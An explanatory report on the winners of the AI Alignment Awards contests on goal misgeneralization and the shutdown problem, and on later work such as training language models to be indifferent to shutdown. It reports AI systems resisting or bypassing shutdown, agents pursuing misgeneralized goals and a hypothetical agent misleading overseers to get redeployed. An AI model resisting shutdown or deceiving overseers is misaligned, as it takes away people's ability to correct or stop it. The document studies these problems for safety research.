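*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Orpheus16 and Olive Branch, July 2023) reports 118 submissions across the two contests, without a count for each. Seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, for a total of $61,000. Three were for goal misgeneralization (together $22,000) and four for the shutdown problem ($39,000).

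According to the summary at the top of the results, there were five honorable mentions of $1,000, but the list at the end has six. Two were for goal misgeneralization, including one for a person who asked not to be named, and four were for the shutdown problem. The organizers therefore paid out either $66,000 or $67,000 in total.

No entry won close to the advertised maximum. The draft rules promised at least three final prizes in each contest, of at least $5,000 each. If the final rules kept that promise, the judges awarded the minimum number of prizes for goal misgeneralization, and one of them was for the minimum amount. In that case, a prize may mean only that an entry was among the best three, not that the judges thought it had made much progress.

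### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on many different levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

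Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent in a new situation gets stuck or does nothing sensible. Their formal test compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour τ, the sequence of situations it meets and actions it takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is a mechanism that optimizes nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and yet, on average,

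p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that its behaviour is more likely on the first explanation than on the second. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent can use all its abilities in the service of the wrong goal.

An agent can get a decent score despite the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels when the coin could be anywhere. But a baseline agent, included to show how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

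The problem is easy to fix in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to go after coins anywhere. But these fixes require the designers to know which coincidence to break. In the game, they can easily see that the coin is always on the right. A system that does complicated work in the world might learn to rely on any of a huge number of coincidences, and its designers might find out which one only after deploying it. The three winning entries were about this harder case.

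### Goals that come earlier in the chain

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were now useless.

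Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000, argued that goal misgeneralization happens mainly when a system learns to pursue an "upstream correlate" of the intended goal, meaning something earlier in the chain of causes leading to it. Ruthenis's example was parental love. Evolution selects for passing on genes, but people feel love for their children, which helps them pass on their genes.

Langosco and colleagues had already made this observation in the paper on which the contest was based. They wrote that people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, and credited a 2010 paper with the same comparison. Ruthenis added a mathematical framework for upstream correlates and a first attempt to describe how a system's existing goals affect the goals it learns next.

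The coin game can illustrate this second idea, which Ruthenis called path-dependence. Suppose an agent learns to go right before it learns anything about coins. It then gets the full reward on every level, so training does little to make it pursue coins. If it had learned to pursue coins first, training would have done equally little to make going right a goal. The two agents have the same training and the same score, but different goals because they learned things in a different order. Ruthenis thought that someone who wanted to predict the goals of a more complicated system would have to follow its training step by step. A good enough theory would let designers calculate what training would produce the goals they wanted.

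Ruthenis gave two reasons why this might not work. The process might be so sensitive to random noise that no realistic theory could predict it. And even a perfect theory would only determine an AI's basic urges, and an advanced AI might reflect on them, as people do in moral philosophy, and settle on different values.

Wentworth praised the entry for showing an unusually strong grasp of upstream correlates, a part of the alignment problem that he thought most people understood less well than other parts. But he did not find the proposal itself particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis recognized this. The contest's largest prize for goal misgeneralization therefore rewarded an understanding of the problem more than a way to solve it. This outcome suits a contest meant to find researchers, and the draft marking scheme would have produced it.

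Ruthenis was probably not new to alignment, since the entry uses the specialized vocabulary of alignment forums throughout. The organizers gave no affiliation or discipline for any of the winners, but a LessWrong profile from 2025 or later describes Ruthenis as an "agent-foundations researcher", someone who works on the basic theory of what agents are and how they reason. By then Ruthenis was seeking funds for a programme called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" and running a small open prize that offered readers $5 to $100 for finding flaws in it. The programme's title suggests a different approach from predicting how an AI's values form. There is no sign that anyone else took up the prize-winning framework.

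### Simpler circuits as explanations

Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa won $6,000 for a proposal to train an agent together with an explanation of why it behaves well, in the hope that the explanation would cover far more situations than the agent had met in training.

The proposal treats the agent, its model of the world and its goal as one large circuit, which takes in random inputs and produces a measure of how well things turn out. Nobody can check such a circuit in every possible case. Sousa wanted to build a series of progressively simpler circuits that give the same results, ending with one small enough to check completely. Learned rules would translate the quantities in each circuit into those of the next.

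Someone also has to check that each circuit matches the one before it. Sousa would do this in small, possibly overlapping pieces, testing every case for each piece to confirm that if its inputs match those of its simpler counterpart, its outputs do too. A circuit with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion possible input combinations, but if it could be divided into ten pieces with eight inputs each, there would be only 2,560 cases to test.

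Checking piece by piece might also let the explanation apply beyond the training data. The explanation holds as long as each piece receives the kind of input it has received before, even if the situation as a whole is new. For example, an unfamiliar video game level may be made up of familiar walls, gaps and enemies. But a coin in the middle of a level could still cause trouble if some piece of the agent had only dealt with coins next to a wall. The method would then give no assurance of good behaviour, which is at least better than giving false assurance.

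Sousa listed serious difficulties. Finding the circuits looked like a hard search problem that the usual training methods could not simply solve. The scheme needs an agent with a separate world model and goal, and a suitably structured environment. It also rules out any agent it cannot explain, even one that behaves well. Ngo called the entry rough but thought several of its ideas could be promising with more work, especially simplifying the circuits of agents that break their decisions into levels.

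Sousa compared these explanations to the "approximate proofs" that ARC had been looking for. ARC had by then moved from working on honest reporters to working on explanations of a model's behaviour, so the entry applied a current line of alignment research to a related problem. Sousa evidently followed the field, but their original discipline is unclear, and the proposal has no known follow-up.

### Values that serve other values

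Paul de Font-Reaulx, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Michigan, won $5,000. His entry was about an AI that could bring about almost any outcome. People can't tell it in advance how they feel about every outcome, so it has to predict most of their preferences from a few. Many alignment researchers think human values are too complicated to predict this way, but de Font-Reaulx disagreed because people regularly predict what others would want in situations nobody has considered before.

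He developed the argument in a follow-up paper for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, but illness kept him from presenting it, and he later posted a version online. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never seen the cousin around scorpions, but he infers this preference from others the cousin almost certainly has, such as wanting to stay healthy. People want many things only because they expect them to lead to something else they want, so anyone who knows their beliefs and more basic values can work out the rest.

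An appendix to the follow-up contains a formula for this. In a slightly rearranged form, the value a person places on an outcome *o* is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ [V(xᵢ) − V(¬xᵢ)] · [P(xᵢ | o) − P(xᵢ | ¬o)]

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome *o* for its own sake, and each xᵢ is another outcome that *o* might affect. The first bracket is how much better it would be for xᵢ to happen than not. The second is how much more likely the person thinks xᵢ would become if somebody brought *o* about.

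De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she thinks it would raise her chance of avoiding flu from 70 to 90 percent, avoiding flu is worth 50 points to her, and the discomfort of the injection takes away 4. The vaccination is then worth −4 + 50 × 0.2, or 6 points. If she learned she was already immune, it would be worth −4, and she would presumably skip it.

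De Font-Reaulx argues that the usual methods for learning values from behaviour would miss this. An AI that sees Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It then has no basis to infer that she wants to avoid flu, or to predict what she would do if she were immune. A utility function, the standard way to represent preferences in economics, records how much she wants each thing but not why.

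He acknowledged that the entry contained no usable method and relied on empirical claims that could easily be false, including the claim that people are good at predicting one another's values. The follow-up also raises the question of whether an AI should help people act on mistaken beliefs, for example someone who wants to smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

The idea also does not quite match the problem the contest set, because the follow-up assumes that the AI already aims to satisfy whatever values it attributes to people. In the coin game, the agent failed because it had acquired a different goal, and a better theory of its designers' minds would not have given it a reason to turn back for the coin. De Font-Reaulx's approach might help an AI that is trying to do what people want, but it does not explain how to train such an AI.

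### New to the judge, but not to the literature

Wentworth restated the entry's main point in technical terms, saying it would be useful to replace a flat list of preferences with something like a Bayes net for values, showing which values serve which others through many layers. Wentworth called this an "interesting and novel-to-me idea" but said the entry had done little to develop it technically.

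Under the results, a reader pointed out that Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, had worked on such a representation, and linked to two papers. The earlier one, *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013), dates from 1997, though its online copy is more recent. It introduces networks that "do for utilities what Bayesian networks do for probabilities", which is very close to Wentworth's description. In one example, a man has two basic passions, art and a certain model of motorcycle. His love of art makes him want to visit a museum and own a painting by de Kooning. His love of the motorcycle makes him want to buy one and read a magazine about such bikes. He wants money because both the painting and the motorcycle cost a lot. The arrows in Shoham's network run from each desire to the desires that serve it, whereas the arrows in a Bayes net usually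 stand for causes.

Shoham's network represents only what a person wants, and he left fully combining it with a network of the person's beliefs for later. De Font-Reaulx's formula needs both desires and beliefs, since a vaccination has value only to someone who believes that it works. He also had a different purpose, which was to let an AI predict preferences that nobody has expressed. But the part that Wentworth picked out as new was about 26 years old and came from AI research. The philosophical idea behind it is much older, and de Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume explaining that people exercise for their health and want health because sickness is painful.

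The older research would have been useful to the judges and the entrant, because it describes difficulties that any such scheme will meet. Shoham discusses an example in which health alone is worth 2 to someone and wealth alone is worth 1, but having both is worth 5. Adding the separate values would give only 3. De Font-Reaulx's formula also adds up separate effects, so it can go wrong in the same way unless it treats the combination as an outcome in its own right. In *Expected Utility Networks* (2013), which also went online long after it was written, La Mura and Shoham suggest that relying on addition may be why earlier proposals, including Shoham's, had trouble simplifying decisions. They multiply instead, and put probabilities and utilities into a single network.

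None of this makes the award a mistake, since Wentworth claimed only that the idea was new to him, and alignment researchers can gain a lot from an old idea they have overlooked. De Font-Reaulx maintains that people who work on learning human values still don't properly appreciate it. But the episode shows that a judge's surprise is weak evidence that an idea is new. Three specialists made the final decisions, but a reader who knew different parts of the literature found the precedent. Wentworth's translation of the entry into Bayes nets may also have helped, because it made the resemblance to Shoham's work easy to see.

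De Font-Reaulx is the only one of the three winners known to have come from another discipline, but he was not new to alignment either. His CV from around the time of the contest (de Font-Reaulx, 2023) lists a 2018 internship on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an award of about $2,000 for *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, a paper he had presented at a machine-learning safety workshop in December 2022. On the Future of Life Institute's page *Paul de Font-Reaulx*, he explains that he had long thought misaligned AI would be an existential threat if anyone built a sufficiently general system. He came to take that prospect more seriously partly because he had found in his research surprising similarities between models of human thought and the designs of artificial agents.

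He is also the only one of the three who clearly went on to develop his entry. The follow-up uses Bayes nets to supply some of the technical detail that Wentworth had found missing. According to his CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Open Philanthropy gave him $44,770 in 2023, almost nine times his prize, so that he could work on AI safety instead of teaching for two semesters. There is no record of whether the award helped him get the grant. He has since helped write tests of how language models reason about moral questions and influence their users' views.

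## The AI Alignment Awards: the shutdown entries and what became of them

The largest award in either contest, $16,000, also went to a philosopher, Elliott Thornley of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. His entry in the shutdown contest gave two theorems about why the problem is hard and a proposal for solving it. By 2026, he and several colleagues had trained small language models using a version of that proposal, and another philosopher had published a critique of it.

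### Guarding the button or pressing it

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked what it would take to build an AI that accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The agent must tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It must also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system develops.

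Thornley's entry dealt with the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement, a machine that did nothing would count as a solution.

Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, the agent has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, and proved that they often have an incentive to either cause or prevent the pressing of the button.

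Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had suggested balancing the two incentives exactly by building a correction into the agent's goal. The correction would keep adjusting so that the agent always expected as much value from shutting down as from carrying on. Soares and colleagues found several ways such an agent could go wrong. For example, it might arrange for people to press the button after bad news but not after good news.

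### Had somebody already solved it?

When the contest opened, Koen Holtman, a researcher who had volunteered to join the judges, wrote that the technical problem was mostly solved, even for artificial general intelligence. Holtman thought the big open problem was the policy question of how to make the people who deploy AI use the known methods. Several papers backed their methods with mathematical proofs, but hardly anyone on the alignment forums wanted to read them. People there preferred to argue about speculative proposals.

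A reader asked for the papers, and Holtman listed about ten, including several by Holtman. Some work out Armstrong's idea in enough detail to implement it. Others describe agents that stop and ask a supervisor when they are unsure, or that treat a person's wish to switch them off as evidence of what that person wants. Holtman thought the 2015 paper had shown only that one approach failed, but had somehow started a myth that the whole problem was extremely hard.

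Another reader, who had read less than half of one of Holtman's papers, replied that solving the version of the problem that Soares and colleagues had failed to solve would be a big deal, but that it was still only a toy problem. The proofs cover agents whose goals the designer writes down. Real developers train their systems, and the hard part is knowing what a given training process will produce. Holtman answered that until someone builds an artificial general intelligence, people can only speculate about how hard it will be to correct, and stood by the optimistic view.

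Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, both past winners of the AI Alignment Prize, gave a different reason for doubt in *Human Control* (2023). In a comment on the results Orpheus16 and Olive Branch announced, Carey wrote that for each earlier corrigibility algorithm, one could find a case where the agent behaved unsafely. Carey and Everitt want the agent to obey an instruction to shut down and the person in charge to give that instruction whenever there is danger. They also want the agent to avoid activities that would be disastrous to interrupt, such as juggling dynamite.

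Carey's comment bears on Holtman's claim, although it was not a reply to it. A proof that an agent will obey the button is of little use if the agent's owner never learns of a reason to press it. The papers on Holtman's list solve precise versions of the problem, but they leave open how to train a capable system to behave like the agents in the proofs, which Thornley tried to address.

### Two theorems about useful agents

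*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contains the published version of the theorems. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent. The First Theorem states that an agent that prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed will reliably choose to lower the chance, and one that prefers what happens after a press will reliably choose to raise it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

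Designers therefore want an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down. The Second Theorem shows why such an agent is hard to make useful. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts and shuts down either early or late. To be useful, it must prefer discovering more facts to fewer, at least between two runs of the same length.

If the agent is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and three in a long one, and it prefers four facts to three in a long run, then it must also prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. This gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it would gain by making one shutdown time more likely than the other.

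The published paper adds a third theorem, about patience, which is part of what makes an agent useful. Even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept worse results now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents than the results of Soares and colleagues, which covered agents that maximize expected utility. An agent that reliably avoids interfering with the shutdown button has to violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so a designer can look through the assumptions for one that a useful agent could do without.

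An agent that didn't think ahead would be useless. Designers could train an agent to dislike tampering, but it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it had seen in training, an example of goal misgeneralization. Armstrong's correction breaks the assumption that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and Soares and colleagues had already found problems with the correction. In his entry, Thornley chose to break an assumption called Completeness.

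### Options the agent cannot rank

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent, improving one option even slightly makes the agent prefer it. For example, someone who doesn't care which of two envelopes they get when each contains three dollars will prefer the one that gets another dollar.

People's lack of preference between two options often persists when one option improves slightly. Someone might have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and still have none after a small rise in the accountant's salary. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The entry proposed training agents to have such a gap between any two runs that end at different times, while still ranking runs that end at the same time.

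As a result, the argument of the Second Theorem no longer works. The agent still prefers four facts to three in a long run. But it now has no preference between three facts in a short run and either long-run outcome, so it has no reason to prefer a late shutdown.

The idea of preferential gaps already existed. The economist Robert Aumann had studied preferences without Completeness in 1962, and Thornley credits the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang with examples like the one about careers. Thornley's contribution was to use gaps to solve the shutdown problem and to suggest a way to train agents to have them. Geoffrey Irving hoped that people trained in other disciplines would make contributions of this sort.

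Real agents mostly choose between gambles, so they also need a rule for uncertain shutdown times. In a shorter revision of the entry, also titled *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley gives an example that works out as follows for an agent that makes money.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Earned if shutdown is early | Earned if shutdown is late | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | $1 | $3 | $1.20 |
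| Block the button | 10% | $0 | $2 | $1.80 |

An agent that maximizes expected earnings blocks the button. But leaving the button alone earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Blocking has higher expected earnings only because it makes a late shutdown more likely. Under Thornley's rule, Timestep Dominance, the agent rejects an option if another does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Resisting shutdown always uses some time or energy that the agent could have spent on its work, so Thornley argues that the rule always excludes it.

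The rule covers only deliberate resistance. An agent could still block the button by accident, for example by building a lemonade stand on top of it because that is the best spot for customers. The rule also makes agents reckless, because they give no weight to the risk of an early shutdown. If stealing brings in more money than working, an agent will steal, even if people are then almost certain to shut it down.

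Thornley accepts this drawback. In terms of money and shutdown times, the choice between working and stealing can be the same as the choice between disabling the button and doing the job. An agent that avoided theft only because it wanted to keep running would disable the button for the same reason. If an agent steals but lets people switch it off, they can at least retrain it to care about not stealing.

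Soares, who judged the final round, called the entry "a great start". He praised Thornley for breaking the problem into separate assumptions and arguing about which of them a designer could weaken. He would have liked a more concise entry that went much deeper into what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of decision theory.

### Snyder's circle

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable conditions conflict. Snyder's first condition, "sane pure bets", requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown. The second, "weak indifference", requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it is better both when the agent is shut down and when it is not, however the two actions affect the chance of shutdown. An agent that broke this second condition would be giving up value to make shutdown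 more or less likely.

The following numbers are only an illustration.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |

A and B have the same chance of shutdown, and A has the higher expected utility, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer A to B. B gives 1 more than C in either case, so weak indifference requires it to prefer B to C. C and D have the same chance of shutdown, and C has the higher expected utility, so it must prefer C to D. But D gives 1 more than A in either case, so it must prefer D to A. The agent's preferences are therefore circular. Whichever action it chooses, it prefers another, so someone could keep charging it a small fee to switch indefinitely.

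Snyder showed that anyone can build such a case for any nontrivial goal, so every solution to the shutdown problem has to give up at least one of the conditions. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer gives up weak indifference. It prefers C to B because 3.6 is more than 1.4, so it accepts 1 less, whether or not it is shut down, to cut the chance of shutdown from 90 to 10 percent. Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposals, by asking which condition each one drops and how its author justifies that.

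Thornley's Timestep Dominance is close to weak indifference, but it does not tell the agent how to choose when neither option dominates the other. In the revised entry, Thornley tentatively suggests picking the option with the highest expected utility among those that remain. If an agent following that rule were offered the actions above two at a time, it would choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, which is Snyder's circle. Thornley listed a theorem with the same structure, credited to a writer called Audere, as a problem still to address, but thought it could be overcome.

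The current theory avoids this circularity. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proves that preferential gaps between runs of different lengths, together with other conditions, imply a principle called Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility as if it were certain that it could not change the chance of shutdown at any moment, giving each shutdown time a fixed weight regardless of the real probabilities.

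Such an agent always prefers B to C and D to A. But no fixed weights make it satisfy sane pure bets as well, because it would have to put more than five sixths of the weight on shutdown to prefer A to B, and less than half to prefer C to D. Neutrality+ therefore violates sane pure bets, so the agent will sometimes choose an action with lower expected utility even when both actions carry the same risk of shutdown.

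### Shutdown as a way to learn

Elliot Nelson won $6,000 for a proposal to make shutdown valuable to the agent. After a shutdown, people would correct the agent's beliefs and perhaps put it back to work. An agent unsure of its true goal would have a reason to accept shutdown, because it would expect its corrected successor to do better.

Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent thinks two tasks are equally likely to be the one people want. The right task is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so if it carries on with either, it expects 5. If it shuts down, it expects people to correct it nine times out of ten, but to return it with reduced abilities that lower its payoff by 2 in every case. It therefore expects 7 from shutting down and prefers to do so. If it were certain which task was right, it would gain nothing from correction and would resist shutdown.

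A well-known 2017 proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has a similar weakness. It describes an agent that takes a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that shutting down serves its goal. Holtman had pointed out in the discussion of the contest that such an agent becomes less willing to accept correction as it learns more. Nelson's proposal also covers what happens after the shutdown, but it introduces new risks. For example, an agent might mislead its overseers into thinking it had revised its beliefs so that they would redeploy it.

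Richard Ngo considered the entry a step towards describing incentives that persist while people modify and redeploy an agent. He thought that making the task tractable would probably require ways to elicit or interpret the latent beliefs of powerful models. ARC had posed a similar problem a year earlier.

### From coins to language models

Thornley's entry suggested training an agent to have preferential gaps by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for balancing its choices between short and long runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks, including a language model, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thornley, by then at MIT, is the later paper's senior author.

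In one of their grids, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2. If it first presses a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. The researchers want it to press the button half the time, and to collect the best available coin either way. In each round, the reward for collecting a coin worth *c* is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here *i* is the round number, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding to begin with. The constant λ is less than 1, so the reward shrinks as the agent repeats a length more often than its fair share.

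Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. In the eleventh round, another long run earns 0.59 times the normal reward, while a short run earns 1.69 times. The agent can't alternate between long and short runs, because the researchers prevent it from remembering or observing its earlier choices. Its best policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. On Thornley's definition, an agent that chooses at random between two options lacks a preference between them.

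Cullen and colleagues tested their agents on 200 grids not used in training. On a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1, two versions of the agent scored 0.75 and 0.77, roughly what a steady 79–21 split would give. Both versions were also better than conventionally trained agents at collecting the best coins for their chosen length, by 11 and 18 percent. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect that acting at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

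A June 2026 post by the same team, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, has the main results for language models. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks. Before training, Qwen chose the long option more than 99 percent of the time and Llama 79 percent. Afterwards, both chose it about half the time on new kinds of task and almost always chose the better version of whichever length they picked.

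The team then gave the models 500 questions of a type they had not been trained on. In each question, a model could delay its likely shutdown, but it would then score worse for every possible shutdown time, as in the example of blocking the button.

| Result on the 500 questions | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
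| Questions on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging, because the training had rewarded the models only for varying the length of their runs and doing well within each length they chose. None of the training questions had let them give something up to make a late shutdown more likely. In a separate check, Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every shutdown time, so it had partly learned a cruder rule than the intended one. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly in the questions that it could influence a human overseer, and training cut the rate at which it did so from 91 to 47 percent.

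The models chose from lists of described actions, and a 23 percent chance of interfering would be unacceptable in a dangerous system. The team plans to test larger agents in environments where they use real software.

### Critics and other researchers

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes agents that nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that hears a serious request to shut down learns that carrying on may be catastrophic, and if it cares what people want, it will prefer not to defy them. The theorem leads to worrying conclusions only if agents are badly mistaken about human wishes or hardly care about them, and Thorstad thinks somebody needs to argue that agents will be like this.

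The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The strongest wording of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a reason to make shutdown requests clear, and notes that no model in the study was about to cause serious harm.

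Thornley's team presents the proposal as a failsafe for misaligned agents, so the dispute is partly about how much a designer can assume. Agents that reliably care about a clear and urgent request don't need preferential gaps, but if they might not care, a method that works even when their goals are wrong is useful. The team acknowledges that instilling the gaps robustly may be as hard as aligning the agent. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward, but nobody has yet tested this.

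Thorstad also objects that the trained agents lose too much performance. In the example with two coins, an ordinary agent always collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would average 100 and the neutral one 51. The neutral agent chooses the length of its run at random, even though longer runs are often better for its users.

Cullen and colleagues had anticipated this. They measure usefulness relative to the length chosen because an agent that always picked the longer run would have the preference they want to avoid. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense when shutdown is uncertain. For example, an agent can invest by giving up 1 now for 10 in each later period, since this only requires treating the chance of shutdown as fixed. The team has not yet shown this experimentally.

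In a discussion of the June results, someone asked whether a neutral agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley conceded that the proposal doesn't guarantee against this. However, exact copies would also be neutral, and making a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a training process that people could watch for. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to delay shutdown by hiding what it was doing.

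Some other researchers have worked on the topic. Sami Petersen studied whether agents with incomplete preferences can avoid plainly bad sequences of choices, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* grew out of a discussion of that work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem in three parts that closely match Thornley's. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), a paper on testing how agents respond to shutdown, cites three of Thornley's papers. But Thornley and direct collaborators have done most of the development, and there is no sign that any AI company trains its models this way.

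### Work that was already under way

The fourth winning entry was a language-model paper, for which Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen won $6,000. Professional researchers had released the paper in December 2022, only weeks after the contest opened, so the contest clearly did not prompt it. Perez had advised the project, so the organizers divided the money among the other three.

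"Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" describes 154 sets of test questions that language models wrote for testing other models. Hired reviewers agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions, and more training on human ratings made models express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. Ngo valued the paper as a start on automating such tests, though he thought the tests themselves were limited. Thornley later cited it as evidence that existing models sometimes object to being shut down.

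Thornley's own case is harder to judge. The entry contained two theorems, a proposed solution and a training method. That is a lot of work, but Thornley could have done much of it in the five months or so that the contest was open. Thornley doesn't mention in any of the papers when the work began. The 2024 paper lists AI Alignment Awards as one of three funders, so the contest at least helped fund the published version.

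The other two funders were the Forethought Foundation and the Center for AI Safety, a research organization concerned with risks from advanced AI. Thornley thanks the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, for discussion or comments, along with Soares and John Wentworth, two of the contest's final judges. Thornley was an outsider to machine learning but had contacts in alignment research by the time the paper appeared. The acknowledgements are undated, and some of those contacts may have come from winning the contest.

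The experiments had other sponsors. In the June 2026 post, the team thanks the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with mentors, for helping start the project.

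## Prizes that asked for arguments, test cases or finished work

The contests on eliciting latent knowledge, goal misgeneralization and shutdown asked for new ideas about technical problems, and researchers had to judge how good each idea was. Other open contests have asked, for example, for arguments about how dangerous AI is, examples of AI agents misbehaving, or programs that solve puzzles. One recent fund has no call for entries and gives prizes for finished research.

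### Arguments that might change a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published some of its beliefs about AI and offered to pay anyone who could change them. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 20 percent, and the chance that losing control of it would lead to catastrophe at 15 percent. An analysis that moved the first figure to 10 or 45 percent, or the second to 7 or 35 percent, would earn $500,000, and bigger changes would earn more. These thresholds worked something like a score, although the fund still decided whether an argument had persuaded it. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, so the design never got a full trial.

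Open Philanthropy launched a successor contest in March 2023. Each essay had to address either when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked mainly for considerations that changed their own beliefs. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions and six prizes totaling $225,000.

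| Winner | Award | Background | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Halperin and Mazlish were doctoral students in economics | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Doctoral student in computer science, already working on alignment | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
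| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Unknown | By default, there is less than a 1 percent chance that training produces an AI that only pretends to share its designers' goals |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Economist trained at Stanford | Comparable past events can supply a starting estimate of the risk |
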